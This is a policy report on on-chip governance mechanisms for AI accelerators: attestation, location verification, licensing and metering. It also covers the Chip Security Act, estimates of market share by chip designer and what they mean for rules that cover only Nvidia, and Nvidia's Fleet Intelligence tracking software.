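# Binding every accelerator vendor to a hardware governance regime

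## What chip governance features do and why the number of vendors matters

An AI accelerator is a chip built to run the arithmetic of AI models quickly. Developers train and run large models on thousands of them at once. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted exports of the fastest accelerators to China, but those restrictions are hard to enforce. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, explains that once a chip has left the country, neither the exporter nor the Commerce Department can reliably tell who holds it.

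A governance feature is a function in a chip, its firmware (the low-level software that starts and controls it) or its other software that lets an outside party verify, license or meter the chip's use. Nvidia, the largest seller of accelerators, has moved first. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced a requirement for "neocloud" customers outside the United States, which are specialist firms that rent out AI computing. They would have to adopt Nvidia software that can track processors for US government audits. Whether every other chip designer has to follow depends on what the feature is for.

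### Who designs accelerators

"Vendor" here means any company that designs accelerators, whether it sells them, rents them out or keeps them for its own use. Nvidia, AMD and Intel are merchant sellers, which sell chips to any lawful buyer. Hyperscalers, which are very large cloud companies such as Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, buy chips from the merchants and also design their own. Google designs tensor processing units (TPUs), and Amazon's main training chip is Trainium. Many of these custom chips go straight into the designer's own data centres and are never sold.

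The startups include Cerebras, which makes a single processor from a whole silicon wafer where other firms cut the wafer into dozens of chips, and Tenstorrent, which designs more conventional accelerators. Huawei and Cambricon design accelerators in China, and Rebellions and FuriosaAI do so in South Korea. A US rule can reach some of these companies only indirectly, and a few hardly at all.

### Attestation and the root of trust

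Location checks, licences and meters all require the chip to sign statements that nobody else can forge. The chip does this with its root of trust, a small protected block that holds the chip's secret keys and checks all other firmware. This block runs first when the chip powers up. It computes a digital fingerprint of the next piece of firmware, checks it against a value that the vendor has signed, and lets the firmware start only if the two match.

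The block can then answer challenges from a remote server. The server sends a random number, and the block signs it together with the chip's identity and the fingerprints of its firmware. This signed statement is called an attestation. The server checks the signature using a public key certified by the vendor. Without the random number, an owner could record one valid attestation and replay it indefinitely.

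The underlying technology is already in common use. CNAS's 2024 proposal *Secure, Governable Chips* says that iPhones use it to block unauthorised applications, and that Google uses it to confirm remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres. It also reports that chips from AMD, Apple, Intel and Nvidia already contain many of the necessary parts. Several vendors have also developed Caliptra, a shared open design for a root of trust.

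A commercial root of trust mostly protects a willing owner against outsiders, but in export enforcement the attacker may be the owner, with physical access to the chip and possibly state funding. CNAS concedes that existing products do not typically withstand such attacks. It estimated that leading firms would need at least 18 months of serious engineering, and perhaps four years, to develop products that do.

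### Location verification

Location verification is any method of checking that a chip is where its owner says it is. The ping-based kind works by timing messages. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number and starts a clock. The chip signs the number and sends it back. The server stops the clock, checks the signature, and works out the greatest distance the signal could have covered in that time:

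distance ≤ signal speed × (round-trip time − processing time) ÷ 2

Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond. If a server in Singapore receives a chip's answer after 12 milliseconds, and the chip needs 2 of those to compute the signature, the signals spent 10 milliseconds travelling, 5 each way. The chip is therefore at most 1,000 km from the server. The nearest Chinese province, the island of Hainan, is nearly 2,000 km away, so the chip cannot be there. The test does not reveal the chip's street address or what it is computing.

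Response time sets only an upper limit on a chip's distance. Cables bend and routers add delay, so a chip in the next town may look 800 km away, and a slow answer may mean smuggling or just a congested network. An owner can always make a chip look farther away than it is, but making it look nearer is hard, and there are few ways to do it. One is to extract the secret key and copy it to a computer near the server, which is why the root of trust matters so much. Another is to exploit a generous allowance for processing time. If the server subtracts 2 milliseconds and the chip needs only 1, the computed limit is 100 km too short. A careful verifier therefore subtracts only the least time the chip could take. Radio links also carry signals about 50% faster than fibre, so against an opponent who could build one, the verifier should use 300 km per millisecond. This raises the limit in the example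 from 1,000 km to 1,500 km, which still rules out Hainan.

All this needs servers reasonably close to the chips, but not a new generation of hardware if the chips can already sign messages securely. The CNAS working paper singles out country-level location verification as something the industry could implement immediately.

### Offline licensing and metering

Offline licensing can stop a chip, whereas a location check only produces information. The vendor or a regulator writes and signs a permit that names one chip and states how much work it may do. The owner can load the permit from a memory stick, since the chip needs no live connection. The chip's security module confirms that the signature is genuine, that the permit names this chip, and that nobody has used the permit before. The chip then runs while an internal counter tracks the remaining allowance. When the allowance runs out, the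 chip slows down or shuts off until the owner loads a new permit.

An Nvidia H100, a widely used data-centre chip, performs about 10^15 operations a second at a precision common in training. A permit for 2.6 × 10^21 operations would last it 30 days at full speed, and longer at the rates real workloads reach. A smuggled H100 would therefore stop after about a month of running at full speed, provided the issuer learned of the smuggling in time to refuse the next permit. The permit contains no information about where the chip is, so the issuer still needs a location check, an audit or a tip-off.

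The CNAS working paper also lists a second use for licensing, in which issuers tie renewal to a firmware update so that owners have to install security patches. One concern is that whoever holds the signing key can switch off somebody else's data centre. Government-designed hardware also has a bad precedent in the Clipper chip, a US National Security Agency device with a built-in back door to private data. CNAS replies that a well-designed licence needs no secret monitoring and has effects the user can predict, which addresses the privacy concern better than the concern about control.

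Metering uses the same counter but doesn't lock the chip. The chip tallies its operations, the root of trust signs the total, and a regulator or treaty partner reads it. One chip's count is of little use by itself. A 2023 White House order, since revoked, required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations. An H100 working at 40 per cent of full speed would need nearly 8,000 years to perform that many, while 29,000 of them would need about 100 days. To detect such a run, a regulator has to add up the counts from the whole cluster, and the total will leave out the operations of any chip without a meter.

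### What each purpose requires

The most modest purpose of these features is to catch diverted exports, which are chips moved to a place or user that their export authorisation does not allow. The CNAS working paper describes a reported case in which a smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips from a reseller, installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors, and then shipped them to China. Regular pings would probably have exposed the move, because the chips would have stopped responding from Malaysia. Faisal reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged to senators in December 2026 that computers containing his company's chips are being smuggled into China.

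A feature that detects diversion on Nvidia's chips catches diverted Nvidia chips whether or not AMD's chips have anything similar. A rule covering 80 per cent of the chips that smugglers might want is therefore roughly 80 per cent as effective as one covering all of them, at least until smugglers switch to the other 20 per cent. How readily they would switch depends on whether the untracked chips can do the same work. Some vendors hardly matter here, because a TPU that stays in Google's Iowa data centres is a poor target for diversion and a Huawei chip sold in Shenzhen involves no US export to divert.

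When the goal is to limit or meter frontier training, meaning the training of the most capable models, a chip's location doesn't matter, because the run may take place in Texas. Custom chips that never leave their designer now count as much as any others, and partial coverage is much less effective. If a rule covers nine in ten accelerators but one company owns all the rest, that company can train whatever it likes without a meter. The rule's effectiveness therefore depends on the largest pool of uncovered chips that any one developer can assemble, much more than on the overall percentage covered. A pool of 29,000 H100-equivalents (computing power expressed as a number of Nvidia H100s) would be enough for the 100-day run described above.

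The CNAS working paper offers another tool for this purpose, which it calls bandwidth bottlenecking. It caps how many chips can exchange data at high speed, so that a buyer cannot join exported chips into a cluster fit for frontier training. The cap has the same weakness as the meter, since it restricts only the chips that have it.

An international agreement on AI training would need all of that coverage, and each side would also have to trust the other's results, which is harder to achieve. A small number of allied countries hold the supply chain for the most advanced chips and could plausibly install the features, so CNAS argued in its earlier report that coordination should be manageable. But that supply chain doesn't include the accelerators that China makes for itself, and allied control of it gives Beijing no reason to trust a signature from a key that an American company generated,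 or Washington any reason to trust one from Huawei. The report does say that on-chip mechanisms would need to be combined with ownership tracking and some form of physical inspection. An agreement could use those to account for chips without any feature, but this would become more intrusive as the number of such chips grew.

### From the 2024 proposals to the Chip Security Act

Official interest dates from October 2023, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs US export controls, tightened its chip rules and invited proposals for exempting chips whose hardware could limit the training of large models. Two think tanks published papers on the subject in January 2024. CNAS proposed putting a hardened security module on every high-performance data-centre AI chip. The module would block the chip from operating without valid firmware and, where the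 rules required one, a current licence. RAND, a US research institute, examined offline licensing and a scheme for fixing which other chips each chip can communicate with.

From the start, CNAS wanted a federal working group to get the mechanisms into all export-controlled data-centre chips, whoever designed them. It relied mostly on incentives, however. Commerce would promise firms better access to export markets if they built the features. The December 2024 working paper kept that offer but put location verification first.

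Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to make such features mandatory, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version in March 2026. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the revised bill's central provision. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Secretary would have to require a "chip security mechanism" on any covered chip exported to or transferred within a foreign country, and the mechanism would have to allow reliable verification of whether the chip has gone illegally to a destination of concern. The bill defines covered chips by export classification, not by vendor, and accepts several verification methods, including pings and on-site audits. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, objects that the deadlines are longer than in the 2025 text and that merely "periodic" audits would give owners time to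 move incriminating hardware. The first objection is about pace, but the second identifies a real gap if Commerce chose audits. The provision serves only the first purpose, catching diverted exports, and would not meter training runs inside the United States.

The Act could become law as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence policy bill. A press item on Senator Jim Banks' website reported on 15 July 2026 that the Senate managers' package of amendments would include it along with two other measures (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026, *Tech*). The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of the most advanced AI chips to China for 18 months and give Congress a say over other licences, and the MATCH Act would press allies to restrict chipmaking equipment. China's embassy in Washington condemned the plan (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply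 chains*). The House passed its own version of the defence bill in July by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*).

The politics shifted in November. Huang resigned after reports of a relationship with a businesswoman whom US authorities suspect of spying for China, an allegation Beijing denies. He returned to his post 11 days later. House Speaker Mike Johnson spoke of a "developing consensus" for limits on chip exports, according to *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026), a Reuters report published in The Korea Times.

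On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, cleared the three measures for attachment to the defence bill. His was the last approval needed, by Faisal's account. Politico, quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), made the slightly weaker claim that Scott had "for the first time signaled his support". In Marketplace's *Could Nvidia's scandals lead Congress to rein in chip sales?* (2026), Darrell West of the Brookings Institution expected President Trump to sign almost anything in the defence bill because he wants the military spending. In the same piece Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group The Alliance for Secure AI, put the chance that at least a couple of the measures pass at no more than 65 per cent.

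The final text does not appear to have been published by 5 December 2026. The House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA Resources* page lists only the House's own versions, and Faisal, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the negotiated package could appear that week. Until the final text is published, the Chip Security Act could still be changed or dropped. In 2025, Nvidia lobbied with White House backing to remove a similar measure, the GAIN AI Act, from that year's defence bill.

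## Shipment data: how much a rule on Nvidia chips alone would cover

Nvidia's chips supply about two-thirds of the world's AI computing power. A rule that bound only Nvidia would leave out the other third, more than half of which comes from chips Google designed. That gap is large for a rule meant to limit frontier training, but small at present for one meant to catch smuggled chips, because until 2026 Google was the only direct buyer of its own accelerators.

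Chip designers rarely disclose how many accelerators they sell. The fullest public estimates are in *AI Chip Sales*, an open database from Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI. To compare different chips, Epoch AI divides each chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by that of Nvidia's H100, then multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's seventh-generation TPU has a peak rate about 2.3 times the H100's, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. This measure uses theoretical peak rates, while real performance also depends on other factors, such as memory and software.

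### Shares by designer

By the end of 2025, AI chips equivalent to about 20 million Nvidia H100s had been sold, and about 16 million of those H100-equivalents were running, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*. Nvidia had sold more than 13 million of the total, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), and Google's TPUs made up about 3.7 million. Amazon has disclosed 1.4 million Trainium2 chips, each about two-thirds as fast as an H100, or roughly 0.9 million H100-equivalents. Voronoi's *Ranked* charts the largest AI chip sellers by new sales in the last quarter of 2025.

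| Designer | Sold by end of 2025 (H100-equivalents) | Sold in last quarter of 2025 | Share of that quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | over 13 million | 2.96 million | 65.5% |
| Google | 3.7 million | 976,000 | 21.6% |
| AMD | roughly 2 million, together with Huawei | 226,000 | 5.0% |
| Amazon | 0.9 million (Trainium2 only) | 221,000 | 4.9% |
| Huawei | counted with AMD | 132,000 | 2.9% |
| Total | about 20 million | 4.5 million | |

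The stock figure for AMD and Huawei is the total minus the other designers' stocks, so any errors in those numbers affect it too. Epoch AI leaves out Microsoft's and Meta's own designs because they make far fewer chips than Google or Amazon, and it does not track Intel or the startups. Nvidia's true share is therefore lower than the table suggests, though probably not by much.

Revenue figures would overstate how much a rule on Nvidia chips alone would cover. Nvidia took in $111 billion for AI computing hardware between February and October 2025. Broadcom, which turns Google's TPU designs into finished chips, earned about $13 billion from custom accelerators in its whole 2025 financial year. That is a ratio of more than eight to one, while the ratio in computing power was about three to one. The difference is mostly due to price. Epoch AI estimates that Google pays about $12,000 for a seventh-generation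 TPU, whereas an Nvidia Blackwell chip of similar speed costs $33,000 to $42,000.

Both companies have grown quickly since. Somala and You (2026), in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*, estimate that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, equivalent to 2 million H100s and twice the computing power it shipped the quarter before. The whole market was growing too. Juniewicz and You (2026), in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, found that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that pace, quarterly sales would have risen from 4.5 million H100-equivalents in late 2025 to about 9 million by the third quarter of 2026. Broadcom's TPU shipments would be 22 per cent of that total, almost exactly Google's earlier share.

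Other evidence on whether Nvidia's two-thirds share will last is mixed. Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027* reports that Broadcom's AI chip revenue, which includes networking equipment and other customers' chips, more than tripled in a year to $16.7 billion. However, Epoch AI notes that Nvidia had booked no sales of Rubin, its newest generation, by the end of July, so Nvidia's 2026 figures may reflect a lull between products. *Google could build more AI accelerators than Nvidia sells in 2028* (Shilov, 2026) reports one analyst's forecast of that outcome. The forecast is for numbers of chips, which can differ greatly from computing power, but it is a good reason not to write a rule that assumes Nvidia's share will last.

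### How Epoch AI makes the estimates

Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's shipments from the revenue the company reports each quarter. It splits that revenue between chip models using remarks from earnings calls, then divides each part by an estimated average price. The results can be checked against figures from Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million chips of the H100's generation and 6 million of the following one, Blackwell, outside China. He counted the two pieces of silicon in each Blackwell chip separately, so the second figure amounts to 3 million chips. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million and 2.5 million, which is slightly high for the older chips and about 15 per cent low for the newer ones, but close for an estimate built from prices. Huang's figures alone come to about 11.6 million H100-equivalents before adding older chips, sales to China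 and the last two months of the year, so a total above 13 million is plausible.

Google publishes no such figures, so Epoch AI estimates TPU shipments from Broadcom's revenue. Broadcom reported about $20 billion of AI chip revenue in its 2025 financial year and said that roughly 65 per cent came from custom accelerators. Analysts attribute about 90 per cent of that share to Google, which gives about $12 billion. Epoch AI then estimates the production cost of each TPU generation from its silicon, memory, packaging and assembly, and adds a profit margin of around 60 per cent for Broadcom. The resulting median price is $4,100 for the sixth-generation chip and $12,000 for the seventh. The $12 billion would buy 2.9 million sixth-generation chips or 1 million seventh-generation chips, so the estimate depends heavily on the production mix, about which Google says little. When Epoch AI revised its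 assumptions about the mix and Broadcom's margins in January 2026, its estimate of the number of TPUs rose by 5 per cent and its estimate of their computing power rose by 36 per cent.

The estimate for Amazon changed even more. Epoch AI had inferred about 2.5 million Trainium2 chips from satellite images of two data-centre sites, company statements about the sites, and guesses about their share of Amazon's fleet. Amazon then announced 1.4 million. Estimates of Huawei's output are no more certain, ranging for 2025 from 200,000 chips, according to the US Commerce Department, to about 800,000, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis. The Commerce figure, however, may cover only chips made entirely within China.

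Most of Epoch AI's 90 per cent intervals span about a factor of two. That is a lot of uncertainty about how many TPUs Google bought in a given quarter, but it matters less for Nvidia's overall share. The interval for Google's whole TPU stock is 3.1 to 4.5 million, and going from the low end to the high end reduces Nvidia's share of the total only from about 67 to 63 per cent.

### Frontier models trained without Nvidia

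Google's Gemini models are the clearest case, because Google DeepMind trains and runs them mainly on TPUs. Google owned about 1.2 million H100-equivalents of Nvidia chips at the end of 2025, so a rule on Nvidia chips would affect the company. But it had three times as much computing power in TPUs, and it rents some of its Nvidia chips to cloud customers.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, rents a mix of Trainium2 chips, TPUs and Nvidia chips. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic had the use of about 1.19 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and that Trainium2 chips made up about half of its fleet by electrical power (range 35 to 70 per cent). An Amazon campus built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, held about 700,000 Trainium2 chips, or 470,000 H100-equivalents. According to Epoch AI, the campus became the world's largest AI data centre by computing power in June 2025.

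The mix of chips a company has is weaker evidence of which chips trained its models than a training record would be. Anthropic could train a model on one kind of chip and serve customers from another, and Epoch AI's figures do not say which chips produced which Claude. They do show that Anthropic had enough Trainium chips in one place to train a frontier model on them. Anthropic is also adding both Nvidia chips and Google's TPUs. In May 2026 it agreed to rent the whole of Colossus 1, a data centre near Memphis with over 220,000 Nvidia chips. It has also committed to at least a million TPUs, according to SemiAnalysis. *AI* (Parekh 2026), a newsletter commentary on Google's chip sales, puts Anthropic's TPU-related spending commitments at roughly $400 billion.

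The other three of the five largest developers that Epoch AI tracks mostly used merchant chips in 2025. OpenAI and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) relied on Nvidia, and Meta used Nvidia chips, with AMD supplying about a fifth of its fleet. Google DeepMind and Anthropic together had 45 per cent of the five developers' computing power in December 2025, based on median estimates in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Non-Nvidia chips are thus at least as common among frontier developers as in the market as a whole.

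Chip use is different among developers behind the frontier. Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* looked at the 4,000 most-downloaded models on the company's model-sharing platform in May 2026, which excludes closed models such as Claude. Many leading developers on the platform had trained at least one model on Nvidia chips, while few besides Google used TPUs. Zhipu AI was the only notable developer whose documents recorded training on Huawei's chips. News reports say that DeepSeek has used them too, but its documentation does not mention this. Because so many developers disclose nothing about their hardware, the survey is stronger evidence that a chip was used than that it was not.

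### The coverage calculation

The training question comes down to one inequality. Let S be the world's stock of AI computing power, s Nvidia's share of it, and a the fraction of the non-Nvidia remainder that a single company holds. Let R be the computing power needed for one frontier training run. A rule on Nvidia chips alone fails to bind that company when

a(1 − s)S ≥ R

According to Epoch AI, the largest training run with a public estimate is that of Grok 4, a SpaceXAI model, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. A run of 10^26 operations would occupy 29,000 H100s for 100 days, so a run five times as large needs about 145,000 H100-equivalents (R) for the same period.

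At the end of 2025, S was 20 million and s about 0.65, which leaves 7 million H100-equivalents outside the rule. Google's TPUs were 3.7 million of those, so a is about 0.53:

0.53 × 0.35 × 20 million ≈ 3.7 million

Google could have assembled R about 26 times over without using an Nvidia chip. It was not the only company above the line.

| Company and chips, end of 2025 | H100-equivalents | Multiple of R |
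|---|---|---|
| Google, all TPUs | 3.7 million | 26 |
| Amazon, all Trainium2 | 0.9 million | 6 |
| Anthropic, Trainium2 at New Carlisle (part of Amazon's total) | 470,000 | 3 |
| Meta, AMD chips | 460,000 | 3 |

These multiples somewhat overstate how many runs the companies could do at once. Some of the chips were not yet installed, and most of the rest were used for search, advertising or paying customers. Epoch AI estimates that 69 per cent of Google's chips were operational and that DeepMind could use 46 per cent of those. If TPUs followed the same pattern, DeepMind had TPUs equivalent to about 1.2 million H100s, still enough for eight such runs at once. Using the low end of every range gives 540,000, enough for nearly four.

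The inequality also leaves out the connections between chips. Chips in a training run must exchange data quickly, so a million TPUs spread over several continents do not form one cluster. The New Carlisle figure is therefore more informative than Google's much larger one, because it counts chips on a single campus.

For an Nvidia-only rule to work, Nvidia's share s would have to exceed 98.6 per cent, assuming Google holds 53 per cent of the remainder. Below that, Google's TPUs alone would be enough to reach R. Nvidia's share in the shipment data is 65 per cent, and no plausible error in the data would close that gap. Even if Epoch AI's estimate for TPUs were ten times too high, Google would still have enough.

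A larger R makes the rule slightly more effective. Training runs have grown about fivefold a year since 2020, while the world's stock grew by a factor of 2.6 in the latest year measured in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li 2026). A run ten times the size of Grok 4's would need about 1.45 million H100-equivalents for 100 days. New Carlisle, which had grown to roughly 700,000 by mid-2026, would be too small to finish it in that time. But Broadcom shipped about 3 million H100-equivalents of TPUs in the second and third quarters of 2026 alone, on top of the 3.7 million at the end of 2025. Some of those went to outside customers, but Google would have to have given up most of them to have fewer than 1.45 million. If the total stock has doubled to 40 million and Google's fraction of the non-Nvidia stock is unchanged, Nvidia would still need a share of about 93 per cent for the rule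 to bind.

### Diverted chips are nearly all Nvidia's

Smugglers have bought from a much narrower market. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* cites an estimate by Grunewald and Fist, which carries significant uncertainty, that over 100,000 Nvidia A100s and H100s reached China in 2024 in breach of US export controls. It adds that smuggling continued through 2025, when several reports described Nvidia shipments worth billions of dollars. At the end of 2025, Chinese companies lawfully held about a million H100-equivalents, including Huawei chips, or just over 5 per cent of the world total. On the 2024 estimate, a single year's smuggling would supply more than half of R if most of the chips were H100s and one buyer could gather them all.

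An estimate of smuggled Nvidia chips can't show how many AMD chips were smuggled, but the market gives a separate reason to expect few. Of the designers in Epoch AI's data, only Nvidia and AMD were selling chips in late 2025 that a smuggler could order and would need to smuggle. Nvidia accounted for 93 per cent of the computing power the two sold in the last quarter of that year, so a smuggler who picked chips at random would have ended up mostly with Nvidia's. AMD's chips are probably scarcer on the resale market than its 7 per cent share suggests, since Epoch AI attributes most of AMD's sales to Meta and Microsoft.

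So a rule on Nvidia chips alone would be nearly enough to catch the kind of diversion that happens now. A location check on every Nvidia chip would cover two-thirds of the world's computing power but more than nine-tenths of what smugglers can readily buy. The second figure depends on Google keeping its own chips, called TPUs, off the open market, and Google has stopped doing so. Meta is a TPU customer, OpenAI said in October 2026 that it plans to buy TPUs, and Oracle will rent them out. If half of the TPUs from the last quarter of 2025 had gone to outside buyers, Nvidia's share of the chips on sale would have been 81 per cent instead of 93. The first outside customers are a handful of very large companies, which are unlikely fronts for smugglers, but smaller cloud firms would be more plausible ones.

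### How buyers and vendors would respond

These shares describe a market without such a rule, and a rule would give some buyers a reason to change what they buy. AMD sells enough chips that smugglers could switch to it entirely. It sold 226,000 H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025, about nine times the quarterly rate of smuggling in Grunewald and Fist's estimate. Whether smugglers would switch depends on how well their customers' software runs on AMD chips and how much those customers mind being tracked, and shipment totals don't measure either.

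Later shipment data would not easily show whether buyers were switching vendors to avoid the rule, because large buyers are already moving away from Nvidia for reasons unrelated to governance. Epoch AI cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that a seventh-generation TPU costs 44 per cent less per hour to own and run than a comparable Nvidia chip. OpenAI has signed deals for AMD and Trainium chips, and CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that Broadcom has begun shipping OpenAI's own first accelerator. If Nvidia's share fell by five points in the year after a rule took effect, shipment totals would not distinguish buyers avoiding the rule from buyers seeking a lower price.

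Vendors' sales are just as hard to interpret. A rival outside the rule might sell more because it advertised the absence of tracking, or because it adopted tracking itself to reassure regulators. Comparing its customers would be more informative than looking at its total sales. Nvidia's tracking requirement covers neoclouds outside the United States, so a shift towards AMD among those firms, with no similar shift among American neoclouds, would be reasonable evidence of avoidance. Epoch AI's ownership data could not show whether any of the chips then went to China, because Epoch does not model smuggled chips.

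## What has happened while Nvidia acted alone

Between December 2025 and November 2026, Nvidia went from offering optional monitoring software to requiring one group of customers to use it, before any law obliged the company to do so. This is the closest thing so far to a trial of single-vendor adoption, and the results are limited. The software runs on fewer than 2 per cent of Nvidia's recent data-centre chips, the chips' operators can switch it off, and Nvidia introduced the requirement during a scandal that gave it other reasons to act.

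### From an optional tool to a requirement

For much of 2025, Nvidia denied that there was a smuggling problem. "There's no evidence of any AI chip diversion," Huang said on a trip to Taiwan. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* contrasts that remark with reports of H100s on open sale in Shenzhen. Nvidia also rejected the idea of a remote off switch, saying in August that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors" because hackers could exploit them (Export Compliance Daily, 2025).

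That December, according to TechInformed, Reuters reported that Nvidia had built a tool to estimate which country a chip was running in and had demonstrated it privately to customers. An Nvidia spokesperson told Tom's Hardware about software for monitoring the health and inventory of a fleet of chips, but did not formally confirm that it could locate them. Nvidia's blog post called the service opt-in and customer-installed, and repeated that the company's chips had no tracking hardware, kill switches or backdoors. Nvidia put the software, called Fleet Intelligence, on general release in May 2026, free of charge.

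In November 2026 Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsors the Chip Security Act, told MIT Technology Review how Nvidia's representatives had responded to the bill in private. He recalled their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). In March the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), the trade body to which Nvidia belongs, had called the same measures "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster's account is the recollection of one supporter of the bill. He says Nvidia put nothing in writing, and the company did not respond to requests for comment. His account is still plausible, because Nvidia had by then been shipping software that does part of what the bill would require for six months.

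On 30 November, Nvidia announced that neoclouds outside the United States would have to use Fleet Intelligence. Huang had resigned and returned that same month. BIS had also issued new rules that require a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026). The day after the announcement, House members questioned Huang behind closed doors for more than 11 hours, according to *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026).

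Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) points out that Nvidia gave no start date. Nvidia's announcement also mentions no penalty for customers who fail to comply. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relays a report that cloud providers there must join a monitoring programme to qualify as official Nvidia partners, so withholding partner status is one possible sanction.

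### What the software measures and who controls it

To use Fleet Intelligence, a data centre's operator installs a small program, called an agent, on each server. According to the notes that Nvidia (2026) published with the source code, the agent reads the chips' temperature, power use, workload and errors, along with details of the server's memory, disks and network. It sends this data to a cloud service that Nvidia runs.

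Once a day, or on demand, the service also uses attestation to check that each chip is genuine and its firmware untampered. According to Nvidia's launch post, this check covers only the two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. Nvidia also receives readings from the H100, from the generation before Blackwell, but without signed proof of which chip produced them.

Nvidia has published much less about how the software determines location. Reuters described a method based on how long messages take to travel between the customer's machines and Nvidia's servers, and EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) describes the required software in the same way. Voltgrid News, citing the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, which is more than enough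 to tell Malaysia from China.

It is harder to ensure that the right machine replies. Unless the chip itself signs the timed reply, a server left behind in Malaysia could answer for chips in Shenzhen. TechInformed describes the location function as an addition to the chips' existing security features, which suggests that the chip does sign, but Nvidia's launch post leaves this unclear. The site names on the dashboard do not help, because the operator's own agent supplies them, according to Nvidia's *Inventory* guide.

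Operators see their chips on a dashboard that Nvidia hosts. Nvidia also receives the data, and plans to collect anonymous fault records from all users to help predict failures. The US government apparently has no live feed. Nvidia says customers use the tool to verify the identity and location of their chips when BIS audits them.

The agent is easy to switch off. Nvidia's *Usage* guide gives one command that stops it and another that deletes its credentials, after which it sends Nvidia nothing until the operator enrols it again. Both are ordinary functions in maintenance software, but here they let a smuggler disconnect the tracker before moving the chips. A sudden loss of contact would still be a useful warning if somebody followed it up, and Nvidia says it will keep inspecting customers' sites. Nvidia could not disable the missing chips, although Tom's Hardware suggests that data from any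 smuggled chips that did report from China might help the company work out how they got there.

The requirement exempts most customers, including American neoclouds, the hyperscalers, and foreign companies, universities and governments that run their own servers. It may also miss the usual smugglers. Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, told Transformer that smuggling usually involves re-export by a shell company or distributor in a third country such as Malaysia. Distributors are not cloud providers, and a shell company can misdescribe its business to avoid the requirement.

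Nvidia says that Fleet Intelligence covers over 100,000 chips. By Huang's figures, Nvidia had already shipped about 7 million chips of its two latest generations outside China by October 2025, so coverage is at most about 1.5 per cent, and probably well below that after another year of sales. The tool went on general release only in May, and adoption may still speed up. But uptake so far is poor evidence for relying on customers to volunteer, since a tool that is free and helps operators find faulty hardware has reached about as many chips as smugglers are thought to have taken to China in 2024 alone.

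### AMD, Intel and the other sellers

AMD's lobbying is the clearest evidence of its public position. Mills (2026), in *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD*, reported in September that Nvidia and AMD were pressing the Trump administration to remove or soften the China chip provisions in the defence bill. The provision Mills names is the AI Overwatch Act, which restricts sales, so the report does not show what AMD thinks of location checks.

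It is unclear whether AMD or Intel has built a counterpart to Fleet Intelligence. CNAS found in 2024 that their chips contain many of the necessary parts, and either company could have a tool in development or in private trials, as Nvidia did before Reuters reported on it. Nvidia's announcement binds only its own customers, so a neocloud in Jakarta that objects to the software can avoid the requirement by buying from AMD, though BIS's new licensing rules cover advanced chips from any designer.

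### China's questions about backdoors

In 2025 China's main cybersecurity regulator summoned Nvidia to ask whether its products contained backdoors that would let the United States bypass their security. American Bazaar attributes the summons to American calls for chip verification, while Transformer says only that the proposed legislation "appears to have fueled" Chinese concerns. Nvidia responded with its August statement on kill switches.

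The summons came at least four months before anyone outside Nvidia and its customers knew about the location software, so it doesn't show what happens to a vendor that adopts tracking alone, although people often treat it as a warning to such vendors. At the time, Beijing knew of a bill that would cover every American vendor, and it knew that Nvidia was the largest. A universal rule might spread such suspicion more evenly between Nvidia and AMD, but Huawei would keep its advantage because it could still offer Chinese buyers a chip with no American tracking. The cost to Nvidia is hard to estimate because Washington kept changing which chips the company could sell in China. In December 2025, President Trump said that he would allow sales of the H200, a chip from the H100's generation, in return for a 25 per cent fee.

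### The industry's case against a mandate

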